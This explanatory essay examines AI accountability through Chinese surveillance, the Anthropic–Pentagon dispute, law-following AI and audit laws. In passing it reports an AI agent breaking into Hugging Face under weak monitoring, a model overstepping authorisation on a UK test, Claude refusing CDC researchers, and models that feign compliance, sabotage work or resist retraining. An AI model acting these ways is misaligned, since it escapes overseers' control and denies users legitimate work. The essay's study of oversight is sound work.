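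Like the well-known failures of Grok and OpenAI's agents, these cases can't show how often AI harms people. MASAI was also a carefully supervised research project, and a busy hospital might not match that supervision. But the cases make it unlikely that the harm came mainly from software pursuing goals of its own. The Dutch model was used to find incorrect applications and the feeds were optimized for engagement, as their owners had intended.

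### Whether it would have happened without AI

Much of the Dutch harm would have happened even without the model. Politicians had demanded a hard line, the law allowed ruinous repayments, and human investigators pursued groups of parents on suspicion. The model made it easier to sort a very large number of applications and made the use of citizenship seem neutral. Nationality already appeared in staff's own searches, so they might still have discriminated without it, but less systematically.

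Insurers also refused care long before they had such tools. Senate investigators found that CVS, the third of the large insurers, had saved more than $660 million in 2018 by refusing requests for inpatient care. AI probably made each decision faster and more uniform. A nurse who reviews cases by hand may need half an hour to justify a refusal, and may approve a doubtful case because she has no time or feels sorry for the patient. A forecast gives her a number to cite, and her manager can hold her to it. This could explain some of the rise in UnitedHealthcare's refusals, but separating its effect from that of the other changes would require records of what reviewers decided with and without the forecast.

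The feeds depend on machine learning much more. No staff could order posts separately for each of hundreds of millions of people, or adjust the order after every click. Nineteenth-century newspapers also sold outrage, but every reader got the same front page, and an editor could see what was on it. Guess and colleagues' experiment suggests that some hostile content would have spread without ranking, but a feed tailored to each person's weaknesses could not have existed without machine learning.

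The Swedish gains also depended on AI. Two radiologists already read every image, and adding more radiologists might have found some of the same cancers, but at a cost the service was trying to avoid. The service had long wanted to find cancers early and had the doctors, hospitals and records to act on what it found. AI let it find more cancers early with 44% less reading by radiologists.

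## Whether anyone can still refuse the people in charge

Dutch officials carried out the checks that ruined families, and insurers' staff followed the forecasts their managers gave them. But leaders who want to do something worse have usually had to worry that soldiers, officials, suppliers or engineers would refuse. If AI can do these people's work, leaders need their consent less. Some researchers therefore want AI systems that can also refuse.

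### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on how AI changes a government's hold over its people comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. The purchasing records included 28,023 contracts that police and other security agencies signed with facial-recognition companies.

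The researchers first found that unrest in a prefecture, an administrative area below the province, led its police to buy more facial recognition in the next quarter. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, about 18 events, purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 of a contract. The average prefecture signed 1.7 contracts a quarter.

A booming city might have both more protests and more money for cameras. The study therefore controlled for local output, population and government revenue. It then used only the differences in unrest predicted by the weather and by unrest elsewhere in China that day. This gave a larger effect, between 0.35 and 0.38. But that result depends partly on how the software randomly divides the data. Over 100 such divisions, the median was 0.24, so the lower estimate seems safer.

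Testing whether the purchases worked was harder, because police buy this technology where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues found that weather favourable to protest led to less unrest where the police had already bought more facial recognition. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no such difference, which suggests that the effect came from police use rather than local prosperity. Agencies that bought more facial recognition also hired fewer police afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk staff. An officer who recognises a neighbour in a crowd can keep quiet about it, so a force with fewer officers on the street has fewer people who can refuse in this way.

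The study doesn't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. News reports miss some protests, and a fall in protests doesn't show whether people are more content or more frightened. Police officers still have to make the arrests.

Later work describes newer tools but doesn't measure their effect on protest. *The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, reports that Chinese authorities are developing language models to monitor opinion in minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan. In October 2025, OpenAI said it had banned a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who wanted ChatGPT's help with a proposal to check travel bookings against police records and warn of journeys by Uyghurs. The user could still take the same request to an open model.

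### What the Pentagon asked for

A supplier can refuse a government more openly than a police officer can, as Anthropic did with the US government in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Department of Defense signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible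 kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Department's secretary, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. If it didn't, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Amodei refused on the 26th, and the next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

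According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the Department, told CNBC in November that Anthropic's terms ruled out weapons development and managing a battlefield, which are what the Department's suppliers do. Those restrictions go well beyond the two in the court's account. The America First Policy Institute, which supports the Department, has a stronger argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier selling the military something vital while keeping control over lawful uses of it.

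### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticism, and had given it no proper chance to respond. In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

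| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose interference counts as a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation stands |

The Washington judges did not reject the California reading of the first law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that they read the second law more broadly, so that a model's potential to fail the military was enough even if its developer meant no harm. The dissenting judge thought this law, like the first, required malice. On free speech, the majority decided that the refused contract term, not the company's public campaigning, had prompted the order, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit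 Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

Much of the evidence was about refusals. Claude had declined some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the Department feared that people could die if a model did this during a military operation. Judge Lin had given this episode little weight, because the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

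The exclusion remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government opposed the request, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed such rulings in three major cases since 2018. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Department planned to move all its classified work off Claude by October.

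### Is a company's veto accountable?

Anthropic had less than a full veto, because the two limits existed only in a contract. The company couldn't enforce them technically or see directly how the Department used Claude. If officials broke them, Anthropic would have to learn of it indirectly and then sue or stop supplying the model.

One company's refusal cannot keep AI out of surveillance or weapons unless the other suppliers also refuse or can't do the job. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. If a government approaches four suppliers that decide independently, and each has a 70% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The government would therefore probably find a willing one.

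But some others want similar limits. OpenAI says its contracts with the Department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If so, the Department has accepted limits from OpenAI that sound much like those it punished another company for demanding. The two sets of limits may differ in important ways, such as who decides what counts as mass surveillance.

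By Bovens's definition, Anthropic was only partly accountable for its veto. It had to explain itself to the Department and suffered severe consequences. But the judges were reviewing the government's conduct and had no reason to decide whether the two limits were wise. If Amodei had dropped both limits in return for a larger contract, the Americans those limits were meant to protect could not have held him accountable unless the company's board or trustees had intervened for them.

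Hegseth's side has more democratic legitimacy, because voters chose the president who appointed him and nobody elected Amodei. That gives the Department a good claim to decide how it fights, but less of a claim to surveil the voters themselves, who must be free from intimidation for elections to restrain those in power. Refusing to sell something also isn't the same as governing, so the objection to Anthropic's veto would be much stronger if the military had no other supplier.

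Congress could settle the matter better than either side. A law against mass AI surveillance of Americans would bind every supplier and every agency, and later voters could change it. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, and that companies should inform such decisions, "not make them alone". Until such a law exists, a company's refusal can give Congress time to pass one, but the next executive may give in.

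### Letters and resignations

Companies also depend on people who can refuse. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse footage from military drones, and Google let the contract lapse. In 2025, it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor.

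In July 2026, employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter about the speed of AI development. A letter like this shows managers and the public that concern is widespread among people who know the technology. But the signatories keep working, so unless they are prepared to do more, their employers lose nothing.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, which makes his warning harder to dismiss as self-interested but doesn't make it correct. A company can still replace one researcher who resigns.

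Staff have the most power when they threaten to leave together, though they may not use it in the public interest. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. The board existed partly to restrain him, so by refusing to accept its decision, the employees removed a check on the person in charge.

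AI may now be weakening this threat. By Anthropic's own measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Suppose 400 of a company's 1,000 researchers walk out. If people did all the research, the company would lose 40% of it. If AI did 26% of the research without human help, the loss would be about 30%, and if AI did 80% that way, the loss would be 8%.

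Those figures probably overstate how fast the decline is. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If the work stops when its supervisors leave, a walkout by 40% of them would still stop 40% of it, and each supervisor may matter more because she now oversees more research. Staff would lose this leverage once the company could trust AI to supervise AI.

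Employees can also tell outsiders what is happening, which requires access more than bargaining power. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's staff warned their managers about weak monitoring, and a regulator might have acted on the same warnings. As AI takes over research, fewer people will be able to notice such problems, unless the AI systems report them.

### Agents that obey the law before their user

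Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents refuse to break the law even for the people they work for. They call an agent that would break the law on those people's orders an "AI henchman". A human official may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI agent need not have either. Punishment for whoever gave the order may come too late, particularly if that person heads the government and can pardon accomplices.

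The proposal focuses on dangerous settings, especially government. There, AI agents would have to rigorously obey a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. Within those limits, they would serve their users loyally. The law would impose duties directly on the agents without having to give them a person's rights.

Earlier scholars imagined translating a few statutes into computer code, which works badly for words like "reasonable". O'Keefe and his co-authors rely instead on language models' ability to read laws as they are written. An AI agent would make the first judgement about whether an order was legal, presumably by working out what a court would decide. Courts would still make the final decision, but many military and intelligence orders never reach a court. If the agent had to accept the government's own lawyers' reading of the law in such cases, a leader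 could get around this safeguard by appointing lawyers willing to call the orders legal.

Doubtful cases are a serious problem because illegal orders are rare. Suppose one order in 10,000 is illegal, and an AI agent refuses 99% of illegal orders but also mistakenly refuses 1% of lawful ones. It would refuse about 100 lawful orders for each illegal one. Officers would soon learn to override it or buy a different one. If the agent mistakenly refused only one in 10,000 lawful orders, about half of its refusals would be correct.

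An agent could more sensibly refuse outright only when an order is plainly illegal, and pause for an independent lawyer to review any order it is unsure about. But if the order is to shoot down a missile, a delay can get people killed. The proposal leaves many questions open, including how certain an agent should be before it refuses.

### What developers' own rules forbid

Some developers already tell their models to refuse certain orders, whoever gives them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids it to help any person or group seize an extreme and illegitimate degree of control over society, the military or the economy, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The constitution points out that such attempts have traditionally needed many people's cooperation, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of those "many hands".

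Claude is supposed to judge whether someone's attempt to gain power is legitimate, which is a broader question than whether it is legal. It is meant to consider whether the process is widely seen as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power, and whether the person is acting openly. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, focuses more on particular uses. For example, it rules out helping with persecution or mass surveillance, or undermining people's participation in civic life.

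Suppose a president with a loyal majority in parliament passes a law that lets him postpone elections indefinitely, and asks an AI system to plan how to enforce it. If the courts had approved the law, a system that followed only the law could help, but one that followed Anthropic's rule should refuse, because the president would be escaping the voters' judgement. But people disagree much more about legitimacy than about law. Half the country might regard the postponement as a necessary emergency measure, and a private company would have written the standard the system applied.

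Anthropic's absolute prohibition applies only to flagrant cases, which limits mistaken refusals but leaves gradual seizures of power to the model's ordinary judgement. A plotter could also divide the work among copies of the model. One might compile a list of judges, another find their addresses and a third schedule police vehicles, without any single task revealing that the purpose was to arrest the judges. Human clerks have the same difficulty, though they may talk to each other about their work.

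### Bad laws, retraining and lost control

The obvious objection to law-following AI is that laws can be unjust. China's police can lawfully buy and use facial recognition, so an agent that obeyed Chinese law would help them. In the American South before the Civil War, a law-following agent would have refused to help people escape from slavery. O'Keefe and his co-authors can reply that a duty not to break the law isn't a duty to do everything the law allows, so developers can add ethical limits that stop an agent from helping the police. But those limits wouldn't let an agent help people escape from slavery, because doing so would still break the law.

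The Pentagon dispute shows the same gap in a democracy. "All lawful uses" is close to the standard a purely law-following agent would apply, and Anthropic refused it because it thought the law on surveillance was out of date. Law-following AI would be a good defence against a leader who orders something plainly illegal, such as arresting the judges, but it offers little protection against one who can change the law first.

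A controller who dislikes a refusal can also retrain the system. This is a greater weakness than it would be in an army, because soldiers decide separately. If each of 1,000 soldiers had only a 1% chance of warning someone about a coup, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.99^1000 ≈ 99.996%.

A thousand copies of one model are likely to behave alike, so retraining that stops one copy from refusing orders stops them all. For the same reason, a leader can't bribe or frighten the copies one at a time if the developer has trained them well. But that protection depends on the few people who can change the model. Buying models from several suppliers would help, as would requiring several independent people to approve any retraining of a military system.

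To the person in charge, a system that refuses her orders is out of control. The Washington ruling lets the Department act on this concern by excluding a supplier whose way of training a model might limit military operations, even if the supplier can't interfere with the model after delivery. The same reasoning could count against a law-following agent that the Department thought too ready to refuse. But in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't fully inspect, so buying from another company doesn't remove the uncertainty.

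If an AI agent declines a task openly, its controller knows it has refused and can give the task to someone else. If it pretends to comply and sabotages the work, or prevents its own retraining, it takes the decision away from her. Anthropic's constitution allows open refusal but forbids the other two. This keeps people in charge of a model whose judgement may be wrong, but it also means that a determined controller can switch off one that is right to refuse.

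An open refusal does most good when someone other than the person who gave the order learns of it. Soldiers who refuse to fire on a crowd can encourage others to refuse, because everyone present can see what they did. An AI system's refusal may appear only on the screen of the person who gave the order. If a court or an inspector outside the leader's control automatically received a record of every refused order and every later retraining, the leader could still replace the system, but would find it much harder to do so secretly.

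## Whether laws and outside audits hold controllers to account

An inspector can use a record of refused orders only if the law lets her see it and someone can punish the leader for what it contains. The European Union and three American states have begun to impose such duties on AI developers, and in September 2026 six technology companies accepted a voluntary version at the White House. Most of these rules are too new to judge by their results. But New York City has regulated hiring software since July 2023, and New York State has audited how well the regulation has worked.

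### What the rules require

The table sorts the main rules by the parts of accountability in Bovens's definition. The last column shows whether a rule applies to the objective itself or only limits the harm done in pursuing it.

| Rule | What the controller discloses | Who receives it | Who can investigate | Largest penalty | Reaches the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, banned uses | Nothing specific | — | National authorities, EU AI Office | €35m or 7% of turnover | Yes, by forbidding it |
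| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforced since August 2026) | Technical documents, a summary of training content, serious incidents | AI Office, firms that build on the model, partly the public | AI Office | €15m or 3% of turnover | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Documents on risks, data and human oversight | Mostly national authorities | Mostly national authorities | €15m or 3% of turnover | Mostly no |
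| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Safety plan, serious incidents | Public, state emergency office | Attorney general | $1m | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Safety plan, serious incidents | Public, state financial regulator | State officials | $1m, then $3m | No |
| Illinois SB 315 (audits from 2028) | Safety plan, serious incidents, yearly outside audit | Public, emergency agency, attorney general | Private auditor, attorney general | $1m, then $3m | No |
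| California SB 813 and AB 1405 (from 2028 and 2029) | Information about auditors and their work | State agency, legislature | State agency | Removal from the register | No, they regulate auditors |
| White House Accord | Results of internal and outside checks | A committee of the company's board | An auditor working with the company | None | No |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, notice to applicants | Public, applicants | City consumer and worker agency | $1,500 per violation per day | No |

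Only the European bans directly target the controller's objective. The newest took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent or depicts child sexual abuse. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), people can complain to the authorities or go to court themselves. On the same day, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services.

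A ban works well when a product's purpose is obviously harmful, as with an app that undresses people in photographs. It would have helped the Dutch parents less, because the benefits office had a legitimate purpose, finding incorrect claims, and caused harm through what it left out. EU law covers such cases by classifying AI that ranks job applicants or decides who gets public benefits as high-risk, and requiring its makers and users to manage the risks. These duties are the part of the law that comes closest to the best-documented harms, but the EU has postponed them until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

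The three state laws don't cover those harms. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that they share a template that focuses on frontier developers and catastrophes. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If an insurer wrongly refused care to thousands of patients, one at a time, the harm would not meet this definition.

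### Europe's first requests

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the office can demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine developers. In extreme cases, the Commission can restrict a model or have it recalled. Developers of the most advanced models have to assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and report serious incidents.

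The Office first used its powers on 29 August, when it sent two sets of requests, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In one, it asked developers, including some of the most advanced, about safety, outside evaluations and how they monitor models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor joined informal talks about it. The Office can fine a company for a false or incomplete answer, and can test the model itself if the answers aren't good enough.

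In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which stressed that the requests did not mean anyone had broken the law. So far, developers have had to answer questions from a body that can punish them, but nobody outside yet knows whether the answers were good or whether any model changed because of them.

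The possible fines under the EU's AI Act are large enough to matter. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could owe €1.5 billion. In Illinois, a company with $50 billion in revenue would owe at most $1 million for a first violation, about ten minutes of revenue. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says he expects European regulators to issue more orders than big fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt a company more than a fine.

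The enforcement of another European law suggests that a regulator can change what a system favours. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms treat competitors. By mid-September, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), Google had stopped favouring its other services in its search results. The fine may not have been the only reason, but Google had strong financial reasons to keep its old ranking. The Digital Markets Act specifically prohibits platforms from favouring their own services. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, however, mostly require developers to document and manage risks, so a developer could comply with them and still train its chatbot to keep people talking for as long as possible.

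The public also has less access to the AI Office than companies do. Individuals can file formal complaints about certain AI systems, but not about a developer's failure to meet its duties, such as safety testing, for a general-purpose model. Companies that build products on the model can complain about such failures, and the developer's staff can report them anonymously.

### What an Illinois auditor would check

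Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from disclosure to verification. Under the California and New York laws, a developer publishes a plan for managing catastrophic risks and reports on its own compliance. From 2028, Illinois will also require annual outside audits of developers with over $500 million in revenue whose models took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train.

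The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official version from before the governor signed it, sets out the procedure. Under this version, the developer writes a plan that covers how it tests for dangerous abilities, what it does about them and how it protects its models from theft. An auditor then checks whether the developer has "substantially complied" with its duties, including the duty to follow its own plan. She can see everything she reasonably needs, though the company may forbid her to copy documents or take them off its premises. Within 30 days of receiving her report, the company has to publish it and send it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The company may first redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from both the published report and the officials' copies.

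If OpenAI had undergone such an audit before the attack on Hugging Face, the auditor would have had to assess its internal controls in detail. She might have found the employees' warnings about weak monitoring and described them in a report that the company had to publish. The law also protects employees who take such concerns to the state, and requires the company to set up an anonymous channel whose reports go to its directors every quarter.

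But the developer writes the standard that the auditor applies. If the developer's plan promises a poor test, the auditor can confirm only that the developer ran it. For example, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on OpenAI's own test of whether it would overstep its authorisation, but did badly on the UK institute's. An audit limited to OpenAI's procedure might have found nothing wrong. The auditor may recommend better policies. A company that ignored a published recommendation would look bad after an accident, but the state could not fine it for that.

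The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the definition mostly covers incidents in which somebody has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if it does so outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour and this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test of hacking ability, so lawyers could argue about whether OpenAI would have had to report it.

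### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Illinois forbids developers from tying an auditor's pay to the audit's findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the next year, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

A field experiment in India shows that the way auditors are hired, paid and checked can affect how truthfully they report. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, picked at random, the researchers assigned the auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal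 limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment made these changes together, it doesn't show how much the choice of auditor mattered by itself. A factory's smoke is also easier to recheck than an AI model's behaviour. But a state could copy the whole arrangement by charging AI developers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and having some of their work rechecked.

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors through two laws, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, according to CIO Dive. One gives a state agency until 2028 to set up a way of selecting organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, according to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The other, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 2029. After that, only registered auditors may sell the audits the law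 covers, and the state can remove auditors who break the rules. Neither summary mentions requiring developers to commission audits, so California may have a register of auditors before it requires many audits.

An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law, according to its summary, bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit. An auditor who hopes to join the company soon after the audit has much the same reason to please it as one who has already applied.

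### The White House Accord

President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The companies agree to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then makes a separate assessment, and an independent board committee receives the results and makes sure any problems are fixed.

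The outside assessment could be valuable because it covers whether controls work, as well as whether the company followed its plan. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common method of testing. The companies will meet to agree on standards. By Bovens's definition, the weak point is the body that judges. Directors can impose a serious consequence by dismissing a chief executive, but they answer to shareholders and might have approved the risk themselves. Basu (2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

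The Accord, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits companies to ensuring that their technology "behaves as intended", which means aligning it with its controller's goals. This would help prevent another Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI did not want, but it would not affect a feed that spreads outrage because its owner profits from attention. The Accord also says that it may make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops. If Congress did so, companies could no longer stop complying when the commitments became expensive.

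### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 is the oldest of these rules and the one with the most evidence. Employers that use certain hiring software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people from different groups. If it selects 30% of men and 21% of women for an interview, the impact ratio for women is 21/30, or 0.7. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but not to improve it. The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it could miss software that rejects every applicant over 50.

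Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a check of 267 employers that found only 14 published audits and 12 published notices. Some of the others may have had nothing to publish, because the law applies only if an employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or lets it overrule human judgement. Each employer decides for itself whether it meets any of these conditions. Outsiders therefore can't tell an employer that is breaking the law from one that the law doesn't cover, a problem that gives *Null Compliance* (2024) its title.

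Most of the published audits met the 0.8 standard, but the researchers cite forthcoming work suggesting that many hiring tools don't. They suspect that employers publish good results and hide bad ones, because a bad result could be used in a discrimination lawsuit. Suppose publishing a bad result brings a 20% chance of a lawsuit that costs $1 million, an expected cost of $200,000. Not publishing for a year could bring fines of up to 365 × $1,500, or $547,500, but only if the city notices. If the chance of that is 1%, the expected fine is about $5,500. In this example, the city would have to catch more than a third of the employers who don't publish to make publishing cheaper.

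New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law caught almost no violations. The State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the responsible agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same set. The agency waited for complaints but received only two in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026* (2026). When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place.

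Applicants can hardly complain about software if nobody told them it had judged them, so better call handling would not have solved this problem. The agency has accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how such tools affect employees, but neither step requires employers to use fairer tools.

Researchers can still learn something from the audits that employers did publish. Metaxa and co-authors (2025) collected all 116 they could find by November 2024, but had great difficulty locating and reading them. A public register with a standard format would have made both tasks much easier and shown which employers were missing.

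Illinois should avoid some of these problems. Only a handful of companies earn enough and train large enough models to need an audit, and they will have to file a yearly statement with the state, so officials will know whose audit is missing without waiting for a complaint. AI developers will still be tempted to hide bad news, and they can do it more easily than employers can, by promising so little in their safety plans that auditors find nothing to criticise.

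### Evaluators who work inside the company

A yearly audit is slow for companies that release new models every few months. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for competitors. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would do the same.

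An outside tester often gets a few weeks to examine a model that is nearly ready for release. An embedded evaluator could follow a model through training, read records of what agents do inside the company and see which warnings managers ignore. Wijk and colleagues briefly had this kind of access at OpenAI, but only after the damage at Hugging Face was done.

How much embedded evaluators achieve will depend on whom they answer to. If they report only to the chief executive, the company can ignore what they find. If they can publish their findings without the company's approval, customers, investors and legislators can react. To stop a release, they would need a regulator's backing, which a voluntary pledge can't provide. The company could also withdraw its invitation when the findings became embarrassing, unless a contract or a law prevented it.

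Working closely with a company can also make an evaluator too sympathetic to it. American bank supervisors have long placed examiners inside the largest banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out what its supervisors had done wrong. Beim found in his 2009 report that they deferred too much to the banks and were reluctant to speak up. Those examiners had the power of a public authority behind them, which AI evaluators invited by a company would lack. Moving evaluators between companies every year or two would help, but they would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes them useful.

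### Rules that suit the companies

Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where a regulator, or the rule it enforces, comes to serve the industry it is supposed to restrain. AI companies have the money and technical knowledge to influence the rules that govern them. California's SB 813 shows how far such rules might have favored developers. California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version in which a private body could certify an AI model, which would protect its developer from lawsuits over harm. Certifiers would have competed for developers' business, and people injured by a carelessly certified model would have borne the losses. A later draft offered weaker protection, a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The official summary of the final law mentions neither form of protection.

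A company's support for a rule is poor evidence of capture, though. According to da Costa, in *America's Toughest AI Safety Law Just Passed in Illinois*, OpenAI backed the law while industry groups opposed it. OpenAI may have wanted an easy rule to avoid a harder one. It may also have wanted to be careful without losing customers to less careful competitors, which is possible only if the rule applies to everyone. The law's contents are better evidence. Illinois lets developers write their own plans and caps fines at a trivial amount, but it also requires an audit that neither California nor New York demands. Developers can follow a federal rule instead only if its audits are at least as strict.

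Critics also worry that such rules protect big companies by burdening small ones. The Illinois audit requirement avoids this by applying only above a revenue threshold of $500 million. If an audit cost $2 million, it would take 0.4% of the revenue of the smallest company that needed one. Smaller developers of very large models still have to publish basic information and report serious incidents. The objection is stronger for New York City's law, because a shop that buys a program to sort job applications has the same duties as a bank. The public also pays for oversight. California officials expected the auditor register to cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year, according to California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025), though fees from auditors should cover part of that.

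### Whether regulators know enough

A regulator needs little technical knowledge to notice that a company hasn't published a document, and over 30 of the first European requests were about missing documents. Judging the quality of a developer's safety tests is much harder. The AI Office is adding 38 people to monitor companies around the world and can interview the companies' employees, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The office also has an Oxford computer scientist as its lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* (2026) reports. The Commission is building secure facilities to test the most advanced models, so it will not have to rely only on what developers report.

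That is a small staff for the task, but regulators don't need to know everything that developers know. They can make a company explain its reasoning, ask a competitor's former engineer whether the explanation makes sense, and fine the company if it lied. In New York City, the agency's reviews were poor partly because it didn't follow its own written procedure or use the expertise available in the city's technology office, which nobody had made it consult.

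### When the government is the controller

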